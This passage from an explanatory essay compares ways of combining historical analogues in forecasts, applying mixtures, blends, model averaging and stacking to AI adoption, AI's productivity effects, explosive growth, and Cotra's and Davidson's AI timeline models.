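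Yao and colleagues also found that BMA can fail even when the true model is on the list. In a test with 15 nested regression models, the largest of which was true, BMA didn't find the right model in large samples, though nearly every other method did. They blame the vague initial assumptions about each model's parameters. BMA averages a model's likelihood over all the parameter values it allows, so making an already vague range ten times wider can cut the model's probability by a factor of about ten. This problem doesn't arise with fixed curves, but if the forecaster said only that the slow curve's midpoint was somewhere in the next thousand years, she would unintentionally give that analogue much less weight.

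Forecasters can stack either means or distributions, and the choice makes a large difference here. Stacking the means produces a blend, using the weighted average of the analogues' values that predicts best. With two fixed curves, this is the same as least squares and gives the fast curve a weight of 0.54. Stacking the distributions finds the best weights for a linear pool. In the adoption example, it gives the fast curve a weight of 1 because both survey figures were closer to that curve. If the year 8 figure had been 35%, the fast curve's weight would have been 0.

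Stacking distributions cannot fix the mixture in this case because a linear pool of two curves never puts much probability between them. Yao and colleagues make the same point about regressions that each use a single predictor. When the true process adds the predictors' effects, stacking the means can recover it, but stacking the distributions cannot.

Stacking also needs more data than a forecaster of AI is likely to have. Yao and colleagues found their method of estimating predictive accuracy unreliable with fewer than five observations per parameter. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) reports more encouraging results from simulations, in which stacking did at least as well as the best single model and helped most when samples were small or noisy. But those samples were made up of separate cases, whereas four annual figures for AI adoption describe one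 technology, and each depends heavily on the one before.

### A prior over combinations

Minka's remedy applies Bayes' rule to weighted combinations of analogues rather than to single analogues. Before seeing the data, the forecaster gives each combination a prior probability of being the true one. Monteith and colleagues did this by giving each of their ten trees a vote of 1, 2 or 3 and starting with equal probabilities on all 59,049 resulting combinations. When they instead drew the weights at random and concentrated the search around the combinations that worked best, average accuracy rose slightly, to 84.02%.

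A single analogue is a combination with all the weight on one member, so the forecaster can use the data to compare a blend with a single analogue. Suppose she gives each adoption curve on its own a probability of 0.25 and gives blends the remaining 0.5, with every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. The table shows how her total probability for a blend changes, first with the survey figures used so far, and then with figures of 27% and 73%, which are on the fast curve.

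| | Surveys find 15%, then 40% | Surveys find 27%, then 73% |
|---|---|---|
| Before any data | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After year 4 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| After year 8 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

A blend gains support much faster than a single analogue does. A figure of 40% in year 8 would favor a blend because it is very unlikely on either curve alone. A figure of 73% is likely on the fast curve, but it is also likely on a blend that is nine tenths fast, so it counts against blending only gradually.

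Even a probability of 0.997 for the blend is relative only to the other options on her list. A single logistic curve with its midpoint in year 9.2 and a slope of 0.33 again fits both surveys exactly. It reaches 87% of firms by year 15, compared with 56% for the fitted blend and 99% for the fast curve. If AI follows that single curve, the mixture will forecast year 15 better than the blend, even though the mixture puts too much weight on the fast curve and the blend fitted the early data well.

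Yao and colleagues prefer, where possible, to build one larger model that includes the separate models as special cases. For adoption, this could be a logistic curve whose midpoint and slope depend on how much firms must reorganise. Riha et al. (2026) compare this approach with selecting a single model, Bayesian model averaging (BMA) and stacking in *To select or not to select*. They report that the larger model had the best expected performance over the range of effects they considered. However, their larger model had the same structure as the true process, and someone forecasting AI cannot assume this of their own model.

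*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more recent method that scores the combined forecast instead of each model separately. It weights each version of a model roughly by the share of the data that this version explains best. The weights concentrate on one version if it is right, as they do in BMA. They stay spread out if none is right, however much data arrives, which is a sign that something is missing.

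This method still forms a linear pool, so it has the same difficulty with values between the curves. Unlike in a mixture, a weight of 0.6 on electricity would mean that electricity best explained about 60% of the observations, perhaps because some industries followed it and others did not. *Bayesian Aggregation* (Yao, 2019) describes a form of stacking that uses such differences by letting the weights vary from one kind of case to another. With enough data on each industry, a forecaster could give the internet more weight for publishers than for steelmakers.

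### When one analogue is right

If AI is following one of the analogues, a forecaster who assumes so will learn faster than one who allows for every blend. Suppose the year 4 survey finds 27% of firms, exactly the fast curve's value. Under the mixture, the probability of the fast curve rises from 0.50 to 0.97, and the mean forecast for year 8 is 71% of firms, close to the fast curve's 73%. Someone who considers only blends, with every share equally likely at first, now expects the fast curve's share to be about 0.70 and forecasts 52%. A forecaster who divides her probability equally between the mixture and the blends forecasts 62%.

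The second forecaster learns slowly because many blends can fit the same figure. If the year 8 survey also matches the fast curve, she will expect that curve's share to be about 0.90 and forecast 89% for year 15, but the true figure will be 99%.

In a test by Monteith and colleagues where only one component was exactly right, BMA had an error rate of 0.006, compared with 0.071 for equal weights. To use each method where it is strongest, Clarke recommends starting with stacking on a wide range of models, narrowing the list as data accumulate, and switching to BMA once the remaining models are close to the truth. But Clarke had in mind simulated samples of 50 or more observations. An AI forecaster using annual figures would need at least 50 years of data to have that many, and would no longer need the forecast by then.

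### What early data can settle

In the first few years, the fast and slow curves are too close together to distinguish with a survey. The gap in year 1 is 7 points, which is smaller than the survey's typical error. Even a figure exactly on the fast curve that year would raise that curve's probability only from 0.50 to 0.57, and a second such figure in year 2 would raise it to 0.72. The fast curve's share in a blend is just as hard to estimate. It must lie between 0 and 1, but its standard error after year 1 is 1.4. The standard error is 0.38 with the year 4 figure alone and 0.13 with the year 4 and year 8 figures together.

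The forecaster can work out before any survey how much it is likely to change the weights. If one of two analogues is true, a figure from year t will on average add d_t²/2σ² to the logarithm of the odds in that analogue's favour. This amount is 0.3 in year 1, 3.5 in year 4 and 26 in year 8. She should therefore expect to keep the weights close to her initial judgement for the first two years, and she can tell her readers which later survey is likely to change them. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have even less evidence to draw on, and the researcher Tom Davidson revises his weights using only the fact that it has not arrived yet.

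## How much AI will raise productivity growth

Economists who forecast AI's effect on productivity often use the growth that followed an earlier technology as a guide. They usually measure labour productivity (output per hour worked) and state the effect as extra growth in percentage points a year. Whether a forecaster blends or mixes the historical growth rates makes little difference if the rates are close together, but the choice becomes important if there is a small chance of much faster growth.

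### Electricity and information technology

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) estimate AI's effect on productivity growth over the next decade from two earlier waves of technology. They compare growth during each wave with growth in the years before it.

| | Before | During | After | Rise during the wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in Europe | 1.8% (1899–1913) | 3.1% (1921–1932) | 1.4% (1933–1938) | 1.3 points |
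| Information technology in the US | 1.4% (1984–1995) | 2.2% (1996–2007) | 1.0% (2008–2017) | 0.8 points |

Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI would add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it matches electricity and 0.8 if it matches information technology. They publish these figures as a range and don't weight them. Their method attributes the whole rise in productivity growth when each earlier technology spread to that technology.

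Suppose a forecaster weights the two waves equally. Her blend adds 1.05 points a year to productivity growth, so after ten years output per hour is 11.0% higher than it would have been without AI. In her mixture, increases of 8.3% and 13.8% are equally likely, and the mean is also 11.0%. Even if the extra growth lasted thirty years, longer than either wave did, the results would still be close, at 36.8% for the blend and 37.2% for the mixture's mean.

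The mixture's two outcomes differ by only 5.5 points after ten years, and few decisions would depend on which occurs. Aghion and Bunel put France's potential productivity growth at 0.5% a year, and either analogue would more than double it.

Aghion and Bunel's second method follows the economist Daron Acemoglu in multiplying four numbers: the share of tasks that AI could affect, the share of those where using it would be profitable, the saving in labour costs, and labour's share of the value produced. In their main scenario this is 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57, or about 6.8% over ten years and 0.68 percentage points a year. Other published values for the first three numbers give results from 0.07 to 1.24 points, a range more than twice as wide as the gap between the estimates based on electricity and information technology. Aghion and Bunel call 0.68 a median, but it comes from choosing one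 value for each number, not from a probability distribution. The method also measures total factor productivity, which leaves out growth from giving workers more equipment, so its results are not directly comparable with the historical ones.

The assumption about timing also matters more than the choice between electricity and information technology as the analogue. Electricity's productivity gains arrived about thirty years after the invention. Aghion and Bunel count thirty years from the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent, and so expect AI's gains within a few years. They use electricity's delay even when they base the size of AI's gains on information technology.

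Computers took longer than that. *AI, demographics and the US economy* (Davis, Khang and colleagues, 2024), a study by the investment company Vanguard, dates digital computers to the 1940s and their first effect on US productivity to the mid- to late 1980s. With a forty-year delay, AI's gains would start in the 2030s, or in the 2060s if the delay is counted from ChatGPT's release in 2022. If a forecaster thinks the gains are equally likely to start now or in ten years, the mixture's two outcomes in year ten are an 11% gain and no gain. The difference between them is twice the difference between the two technologies.

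Both historical estimates leave out any effect of AI on research. Aghion and Bunel compare that effect to the invention of calculus, which led to great advances in physics, and to improvements in glass polishing, which let people see microorganisms. They expect it to raise the growth rate permanently, whereas the gains from using AI in production will end once the whole economy has adopted it. But they find the research effect hard to quantify and give no figure, so any blend or mixture of 0.8 and 1.3 gives no weight to either analogue. Aghion and Bunel also say their estimates may be too high, because they think dominant technology companies slowed growth after the boom in information technology by discouraging new competitors, and the same companies have dominated AI from the start.

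### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about how long the extra productivity growth from AI will last. It compares generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, with three inventions that affected growth in different ways.

The light bulb made workplaces safer and easier to see in. Productivity grew faster while firms were installing it and returned to its earlier growth rate once nearly all of them had it, though output per hour stayed higher.

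The dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into electricity, was a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads widely, keeps improving and leads people to invent other things. Factory owners saved energy when they first replaced belts and shafts with wires and motors, and gained again when they rearranged their machines. Baily and colleagues describe the result as a series of overlapping light-bulb effects, so the faster growth lasts longer than it would from a single one.

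The microscope made research more productive. Baily and colleagues expect inventions of this kind to raise productivity growth for as long as researchers benefit from them.

"Generative AI at the Crossroads" compares generative AI with the dynamo by looking at how widely people use it, what other innovations it has prompted and whether the core technology is still improving. The paper cites field studies in which call-centre workers became 14% more productive with an AI assistant and programmers finished tasks 56% faster. It compares generative AI with the microscope by looking at whether AI helps researchers to observe, analyse, communicate and organise their work. The paper uses patents, companies' earnings calls and the topics of users' queries as indicators, and draws on case studies of finance, health care, the information sector and electricity generation for both comparisons.

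Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and a tool for invention. This is much weaker evidence about how large its effect will be than about what kind of technology it is. They acknowledge that it may matter no more than earlier information technology, whose effects are already part of the historical trend. They also cite a McKinsey survey in which 80% of the firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings.

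A forecaster can't treat the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope as mutually exclusive outcomes in a mixture, because AI can resemble both the dynamo and the microscope. Even the light bulb didn't fit neatly into one category, since demand for lighting led companies to build central power stations.

A blend has a different fault, because it averages effects that may add together. Suppose, with invented figures, that using AI in production adds 1 point a year to productivity growth for ten years, while using it in research adds 0.5 points a year indefinitely. The table gives output per hour as a multiple of what it would be without AI.

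| | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Production effect only | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Research effect only | 1.05 | 1.16 |
| Equal-weight blend of the growth rates | 1.08 | 1.13 |
| Both effects | 1.16 | 1.28 |

No weighted average of the first two rows can reach 1.28. A forecaster who agrees with Baily and colleagues that the effects can occur together should instead give probabilities to four cases: neither effect, production only, research only, and both. Only one of these cases can be true, so she can use them in a mixture.

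She would also have to wait a long time for good evidence about which case is true. Every row in the table has faster growth in the first ten years, so a rise in productivity growth while firms are adopting AI would not show whether the rise will last.

### Vanguard's scenarios

In July 2024, Davis and colleagues, economists at Vanguard, published a forecast that is explicitly a mixture. They assigned probabilities to three scenarios for the US economy and forecast average real GDP growth in each from 2028 to 2040.

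| Scenario | Probability | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI transforms the economy and productivity surges | 45–55% | 3.1% |
| AI disappoints and government deficits dominate | 30–40% | 1.0% |
| The recent past continues | 10–20% | 2.0% |

If each scenario is weighted by the midpoint of its probability range, the mean is 2.2% a year. Any other weights that fall within the ranges and sum to 100% give a mean between 2.1% and 2.3%, so the mean is always closest to the scenario that Vanguard considers least likely. Planning for 2.2% would mean preparing for roughly a continuation of the recent past, which Vanguard gives at most a one-in-five chance.

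The mode is 3.1%, but the median can't be determined from the ranges. If each scenario had exactly the growth rate in the table, the median would be 3.1% if the surge had a 51% probability and 2.0% if it had a 49% probability. But each rate is itself the median of many simulations, so the median of the combined distribution would change less abruptly.

Davis and colleagues contrast their forecast with professional forecasters' consensus of about 1.5% to 2% growth a year over the next decade, which they think reflects a belief that the next decade will resemble the last. But an economist who shared Vanguard's probabilities and had to give one number might well give the mean, 2.2%. She would then seem to nearly agree with the consensus, even though she thought moderate growth unlikely.

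Vanguard has since become more optimistic. In its outlook for 2026, Vanguard (2025) puts the chance of US economic growth reaching 3% in the coming years at up to 60%, and the chance that AI will disappoint at 25–30%. It calculates that about 3% growth from 2028 to 2035 would require AI to assist with roughly 30% of all working hours by 2035, compared with 12% when it published the outlook.

The same outlook shows how an average can fall between the scenarios. This table gives its forecasts of annual returns on US stocks over ten years.

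| Scenario | Probability | Annual return |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect is stronger than expected | 10% | 8% to 10% |
| AI produces 3% growth | 60% | 5% to 7% |
| AI disappoints | 30% | −2% to 2% |
| Probability-weighted average | | 4% to 5% |

The average lies in the gap between the two most likely scenarios and reaches only the bottom of the 5% to 7% range. The remaining 10% also goes to a different kind of scenario. In 2024 the least likely scenario was a continuation of the recent past, and here it is an unexpectedly strong effect from AI, so the two sets of figures are not estimates of the same three probabilities.

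In Búsqueda's *Los “atractivos” y el “debe” de Uruguay según la gestora de inversiones*, an interview published after the November 2026 US midterm elections, a Vanguard representative still gave the main scenario a 60% probability and compared AI's importance only to electricity's. Vanguard's *Market perspectives* (2026), a preview of its next annual outlook, forecasts US growth of about 3% in 2027. The investment company BlackRock expects about 2%, according to Business Today's *Beyond AI capex*.

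If Vanguard's forecast for 2027 is right, that will be only weak evidence for its long-term scenario, because Vanguard expects investment in AI to provide part of the growth. A new data centre adds to GDP in the year companies build it, whether or not it later makes anyone more productive. In the newspaper column *¿Quién sale ganando en una economía impulsada por la IA?*, Davis writes that it may take another year or two to know whether AI will transform the economy as much as the personal computer did.

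These scenarios also don't rest on analogues alone. Vanguard's model uses about 130 years of US data and includes population, government deficits and global trade as well as technology. The 3.1% is growth in the whole economy, so it isn't comparable with Aghion and Bunel's 1.3 points, which measure AI's contribution. Vanguard also sells investments and uses the scenarios to recommend particular kinds of stocks and bonds, which is a reason for caution about its probabilities. However, a company trying only to sell shares would be unlikely to forecast returns as low as 4% to 5%.

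### A small chance of very fast growth

Blending and mixing Aghion and Bunel's two analogues gave almost the same mean. The means differ more if the forecaster adds a small chance of much faster growth. Suppose she sees a 95% chance that AI will add 1.05% a year to output, which is the equal-weight blend of electricity and information technology, and a 5% chance that it will add 30% a year. The table shows output as a multiple of its level without AI, with the extra growth compounding each year.

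| Year | Blend of the rates | Mixture's median | Fast course | Mixture's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.30 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 1.13 | 1.05 | 3.7 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 1.28 | 1.11 | 13.8 | 1.74 |
| 20 | 1.64 | 1.23 | 190 | 10.7 |

The blended rate is 0.95 × 1.05 + 0.05 × 30, or 2.5% a year. The forecaster thinks AI's effect will probably be ordinary but might be enormous. A reader would take the blended rate for a forecast that AI will have about twice the effect of electricity, which she does not expect.

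In the first year the mixture's mean equals the blend. After that the mean is higher because growth compounds, an instance of Jensen's inequality. By year ten the mean gain is 74% of output, and the 5% chance of fast growth accounts for about 86% of that gain. The usual uncertainty range, from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, would leave out the fast course, which begins just above the range's upper end. Both ends of the range would show an 11% gain.

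### Which figure to use

The right figure depends on the decision. A finance ministry that needs a baseline for its budget, and can revise it if growth rises sharply, should use the median of 1.11. The median will be right in 95% of cases, and 1.28 and 1.74 in none.

The mean of 1.74 suits someone whose gain is proportional to output and who can bear the risk, such as a very large fund deciding how much to pay for a fixed share of a country's output in year ten. Few people are in that position, because an extra dollar is worth less to someone who is already fourteen times richer. Someone who values every doubling of output equally would accept a guaranteed 1.26 in place of the mixture. This is close to the blend's 1.28, because averaging growth rates is nearly the same as averaging the logarithms of output. So although the blend is a poor description of what will happen, it can be a reasonable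 figure for valuing an uncertain future.

A government deciding whether to prepare for explosive growth needs the probability of such growth, 5%, and an estimate of the loss from being unprepared, rather than any of the three figures. Preparation, such as drafting laws to tax and share the income from explosive growth, is worthwhile on average if it would prevent a loss more than 20 times its cost.

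### The dispute over explosive growth

The 30% in the example comes from a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, in which the researcher Tom Davidson defined explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. Many economists would give growth that fast no weight in a ten-year forecast.

Their main argument concerns bottlenecks. In Aghion and Bunel's main scenario, firms profitably use AI for 30% of tasks, measured by their share of GDP. Even if AI did all of those tasks instantly and at no cost, and the workers who used to do them moved to the other 70%, output could rise only to 1/0.7, or 1.43 times its former level, in an economy that needs every task in fixed proportions. Under the same assumptions, AI would have to take over about 93% of the work to raise output 13.8 times. Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had earlier made a similar argument, that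 whatever is essential and hard to improve may limit growth, however good the economy becomes at everything else. Research has bottlenecks too. Aghion and Bunel point out that AI may propose millions of new materials, but scientists must still test them.

The historical record is also evidence against explosive growth. Davis and colleagues found that since 1920, the ten-year average of US growth has ranged from below zero to somewhat above 6%. China averaged around 10% a year in its fastest decades, when it could adopt technology that richer countries had already developed. A forecaster who includes 30% growth is therefore not using any analogue in the ordinary sense.

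Critics can add that the tail makes the mean depend on details nobody can estimate. The mixture's mean after ten years would be 1.36 if fast growth meant 20% a year instead of 30%, and 2.50 if it meant 40%. If growth of 30% started only after five ordinary years, the mean would be 1.25.

Proponents of explosive growth reply that the bottleneck argument applies only while people still have to do a substantial share of the work. They have in mind AI that can do nearly all work, including research and the design of robots. An economy could then add workers by building them. More output would pay for more AI and machines, which would produce more output. This would remove the limit that the number of people puts on growth, which no earlier technology has done.

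Proponents also point out that growth has accelerated greatly before. World output grew by well under 1% a year for most of history and by about 3% a year in recent decades. Someone in 1700 who considered only the growth rates of previous centuries would have given no weight to the possibility of such an increase. But that acceleration took generations, so it is weak evidence for a jump to 30% within a decade.

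The researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the dispute in 2023 and concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. They left open how strictly governments would regulate AI and how much physical bottlenecks would slow production. Even an AI that could do every job would need power stations, mines and factories, which take years to build.

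The mean's sensitivity to the tail is a good reason not to publish the mean alone. But leaving the tail out sets its probability at zero, and the bottleneck argument does not justify that much confidence about AI that does not yet exist. The forecaster can report the median, the chance of explosive growth and the growth rate she assumes in that case, so that readers who reject the tail can still use the rest.

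She can also split the 5% into parts that critics can examine separately. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that AI able to do nearly all work will arrive soon enough, and a 25% chance that the economy would then grow explosively, the product is 5%. An economist who stresses bottlenecks would dispute the 25%.

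## When advanced AI will arrive

Any forecast of explosive growth depends on when AI will be able to do nearly all human work. Two forecasts for the foundation Open Philanthropy used analogues to estimate this date. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast compares training an AI with the processes that produced the human brain. Tom Davidson's 2021 forecast compares AI research with earlier efforts to reach ambitious goals in science and technology. Both are now dated, since many forecasters expect advanced AI much sooner than either suggested, but they show how much a forecast can depend on the rule for combining analogues.

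### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra asked when a developer will be able to afford the computation needed to train transformative AI, AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution. She measured computation in floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, took about 10^23 of them.

Nobody knew how much computation transformative AI would take. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation had gone into producing one. She estimated this in six ways, which she called biological anchors.

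Cotra described her estimates as "very much in flux" in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). The weights below come from a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, *Biological Anchors* (2022), and the computation figures come from a summary by the research organisation Epoch AI.

| Anchor | What the computation corresponds to | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
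| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network, with feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Training a brain-sized network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Training a brain-sized network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
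| Evolution | The activity of all animals since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any of the anchors implies | | 10% |

The evolution anchor shows how rough these estimates are. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds, with perhaps 10^20 of them alive at a time, each performing about 10^5 operations a second, for a total of 10^41 operations. The lifetime anchor starts from a brain that performs about 10^15 operations a second for 10^9 seconds, or 10^24 operations. Cotra's median for this anchor was much higher, partly because the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts.

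The three horizon anchors differ in how long it takes to find out whether a change to the AI has made it better. An AI learning to write sentences gets feedback quickly, while one learning to run a company may have to wait years. Epoch AI gives the short horizon a weight of 15% and the long one 20%. Alexander reverses these weights, but the difference hardly affects the result.

To turn her estimates of the computation needed into dates, Cotra projected three trends. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half. She also assumed that after 2025, developers would double their spending on the largest training run every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She gave transformative AI an 8% chance of arriving by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Her median was 2052,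 which she rounded to 2050. She also gave a conservative median of 2090 and an aggressive one of 2040, according to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*.

### Why the forecast is a mixture

Cotra treated each anchor as a hypothesis, and its weight is the probability she gave it. She reserved the last 10% for the possibility that all six are far too low. A blend could not have included this possibility, because "more than any of these" is not a number that can be averaged. She did not reserve a similar share for the possibility that all six are too high.

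A blend would still have given almost the same central estimate. If each anchor is reduced to its median estimate of the computation required, the cumulative weight passes 50% at the medium-horizon anchor, or about 10^34.5 operations. Blending the six anchors by taking the weighted average of their exponents gives 10^34.6. But averaging the operations themselves gives about 10^40, nearly all of it from the evolution anchor.

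The two methods differ more in the tails. The mixture gives at least a 2.5% chance that 10^28 operations would be enough, because the lifetime anchor has a weight of 5% and half its probability is at or below that figure. In a blend, the lifetime anchor only lowers the central exponent by about 0.4.

The strongest case for mixing is the horizon anchors, which divide one unknown, the length of the horizon, into three adjoining ranges. The true value can lie in only one of them, and the mixture leaves out no values between them, unlike a mixture of the slow and fast adoption curves.

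### Roodman's objection

David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, thought that averaging the anchors' probabilities discarded information. In his view, all the frameworks measure the same thing, so a forecaster should look for the value that best reconciles them. Similarly, a surveyor who measures a field with a tape and then with a laser looks for the length that makes both readings least surprising, rather than giving each reading a 50% chance of being right.

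The formal way to do this is to multiply the distributions. If f_i(x) is the probability density that anchor i gives to the value x, the combined density is

f(x) = C Π f_i(x)

where C is whatever constant makes the total probability 1. For two normal distributions, the result is another normal distribution. Its mean is the average of their means, weighted by 1/σ_i², and its variance σ² satisfies

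1/σ² = 1/σ_1² + 1/σ_2²

In an invented example, two equally weighted anchors give normal distributions for the exponent of the computation needed, with means of 30 and 36 and a standard deviation of 2 each. The table compares multiplication with a mixture and with quantile averaging.

| | Mixture | Quantile average | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median operations needed | 10^33 | 10^33 | 10^33 |
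| Standard deviation of the exponent | 3.6 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Chance that 10^30 operations suffice | 25% | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Chance that the figure is between 10^32 and 10^34 | 14% | 38% | 52% |

In the mixture, the first anchor gives a 50% chance that 10^30 operations suffice and the second gives about 0.1%, so the average is 25%. The quantile average has a mean exponent of 33 and a standard deviation of 2, so 30 is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. Multiplying the distributions also gives a mean of 33 but reduces the standard deviation to 1.4, so 30 is 2.1 standard deviations below the mean.

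Mixing the anchors' distributions assumes that the anchors are competing alternatives, while averaging their quantiles assumes that they are imperfect estimates of one distribution. Multiplying the distributions requires the stronger assumption that both anchors are valid evidence about the same number, with independent errors, so that together they are more informative than either alone.

The anchors' disagreement is a reason to doubt that assumption. If two measurements had independent errors with a standard deviation of 2, their difference would have a standard deviation of 2.8 and would be 6 or more only about 3% of the time. The multiplied distribution doesn't widen as the anchors move apart. Its standard deviation would still be 1.4 if they were at 20 and 46.

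Several readers of Roodman's review defended Cotra by pointing out that the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors describe different AIs, at most one of which can be the first transformative AI. It is therefore meaningless to ask which amount of computation is consistent with both. Multiplying the anchors' probability distributions would be correct if the anchors were separate sources of information about one fixed requirement, but Cotra didn't intend them that way.

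This reply is convincing for the three horizons but weaker for evolution, which one reader described as a soft upper bound. Human engineers should be able to search for a good design more efficiently than natural selection did, so few people think 10^41 is the most likely requirement. It would be better to use the bound to cut off the other distributions than to give it a 10% weight as a rival hypothesis.

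Multiplying all six anchors would also fail because five of them depend on the same estimate of how many operations a brain performs each second. A report that Cotra relied on put this anywhere between 10^13 and 10^17. If her estimate is too low, all five anchors are too low. A forecaster who multiplied them would treat one uncertain number as five independent pieces of evidence. A mixture avoids this problem because it needs only the distribution under each hypothesis.

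Roodman's remedy was to build a single framework from parts of several anchors. It would model training at two levels, with each training run corresponding to an animal's lifetime of learning and researchers' search for better designs corresponding to evolution. The lifetime and evolution anchors would then be parts of one process, and the forecaster would not have to choose between them. Yao and colleagues similarly advise building one larger model where possible.

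Sometimes none of these three operations is right. If there are several routes to transformative AI and any one is enough, AI will arrive by the quickest one. Suppose the two distributions in the example describe separate routes whose uncertainties are independent. The chance that 10^30 operations suffice for at least one route is just over 50%, twice the mixture's figure. If developers had to complete both, the chance would be less than 0.1%.

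### Davidson's past technologies

In a review of timeline forecasts, Epoch AI classes Cotra's as an inside view because it relies on detailed data about computation and algorithms. Davidson (2021) takes an outside view in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, when the field of AI began at a conference at Dartmouth College. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI research and whether it has produced artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

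The simplest forecast from so little information uses Laplace's rule of succession, which the mathematician devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains the rule as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). By 2020 there had been 64 years of failure, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. The chance of at least one success in the 16 years to 2036 was 16/81, or about 20%.

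Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given a 50% probability of AGI within a year and a 91% probability within ten years. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly.

He therefore replaces the initial 50% with a smaller first-trial probability, 1/N. In his preferred version, the chance of success in the next year after n failures is 1/(N + n), and the chance within the next m years is

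m / (N + n + m − 1)

With N = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, this gives a 4.2% chance by 2036. A low first-trial probability also makes the failures less informative. After 64 failures, the yearly chance falls from 1/300 to 1/364, whereas under Laplace's rule it falls from 1/2 to 1/66.

To choose N, Davidson used four reference classes.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson finds it |
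|---|---|---|
| Ambitious, feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000, with estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

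For the first class, he listed 11 successful projects, which took a median of 75 years. He then lowered the estimate because the list omits projects that failed. The second class is a check on the method. If the same reasoning implies that several world-changing technologies will arrive every decade, the first-trial probability must be too high. The conjectures have the best data but the least in common with AGI.

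Davidson combined these figures by judgment rather than with a formula. He judged that the first-trial probability should be between 1/1000 and 1/100, and chose 1/300. This informal blend treats AGI as having a single level of difficulty, which each class helps to estimate. The 4% that Epoch AI's summary gives as his choice is the rounded chance of AGI by 2036 that follows from 1/300.

For other choices he used a mixture. He defined a "trial" as a calendar year, a 1% increase in all the research done so far, or a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system. Research and computation were both growing quickly, so those definitions gave more trials by 2036, and a higher chance of success, than calendar years did. His central estimates for that year were 4% with calendar years, 8% with research effort and 15% with computation. He gave each version an initial weight of 30%, put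 the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible, and then revised all the weights because AGI had not been developed by 2020. His final estimate was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs that he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by 2036.

One of Davidson's examples shows how much the choice between a blend and a mixture can matter. He gives equal initial weights to three rules, with first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. After 64 failures, Bayes' rule changes the weights to 7%, 36% and 56%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.4%. If he had averaged the three probabilities at the start and then updated the result as a single rule, he would have got 15%. The mixture gives a lower figure because the failures remove most of the weight on the most optimistic rule. That rule accounts for nine tenths of the average in the blend, where its share can't be reduced separately.

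### When one hypothesis is that AGI is impossible

Davidson gave a more extreme example in a discussion of his report. Suppose someone in 1956 gives a 20% probability to AGI being impossible and puts the other 80% on Laplace's rule. He reported that by 2020 the probability that AGI is impossible would have risen to 92%.

The update needs only the chance of 64 failures in a row under each hypothesis. If AGI is impossible, failure is certain. Under Laplace's rule, the chance is

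1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 64/65 = 1/65

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. By Bayes' rule, the new probability that AGI is impossible is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 1/65) = 0.94

64 yearly failures give 94%, slightly more than Davidson's 92%, which would take about 45 failures. The difference doesn't matter for his argument, but it changes the forecast for 2036. He multiplied the remaining 8% by the 20% chance under Laplace's rule and got 1.6%, whereas a remainder of 6% gives 1.1%.

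He then replaces Laplace's rule with a more pessimistic one. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 instead of 1/2, the chance of 64 failures is 99/163, or 61%. The probability that AGI is impossible then rises only from 20% to 29%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%. Surprisingly, someone who started with this lower probability in 1956 should therefore, by 2020, have thought AGI by 2036 several times more likely than someone who started with Laplace's rule.

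The weight shifts to "impossible" because Laplace's rule assigned such a high probability to early success that failure almost eliminates it, and "impossible" is the only alternative. Few people would accept 64 years without AGI as strong evidence that nobody can ever build it. Davidson took the result as a reason to avoid high first-trial probabilities. A forecaster could also add a hypothesis between the two extremes, such as AGI being possible but likely to take centuries.

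### Why Cotra's median now looks too late

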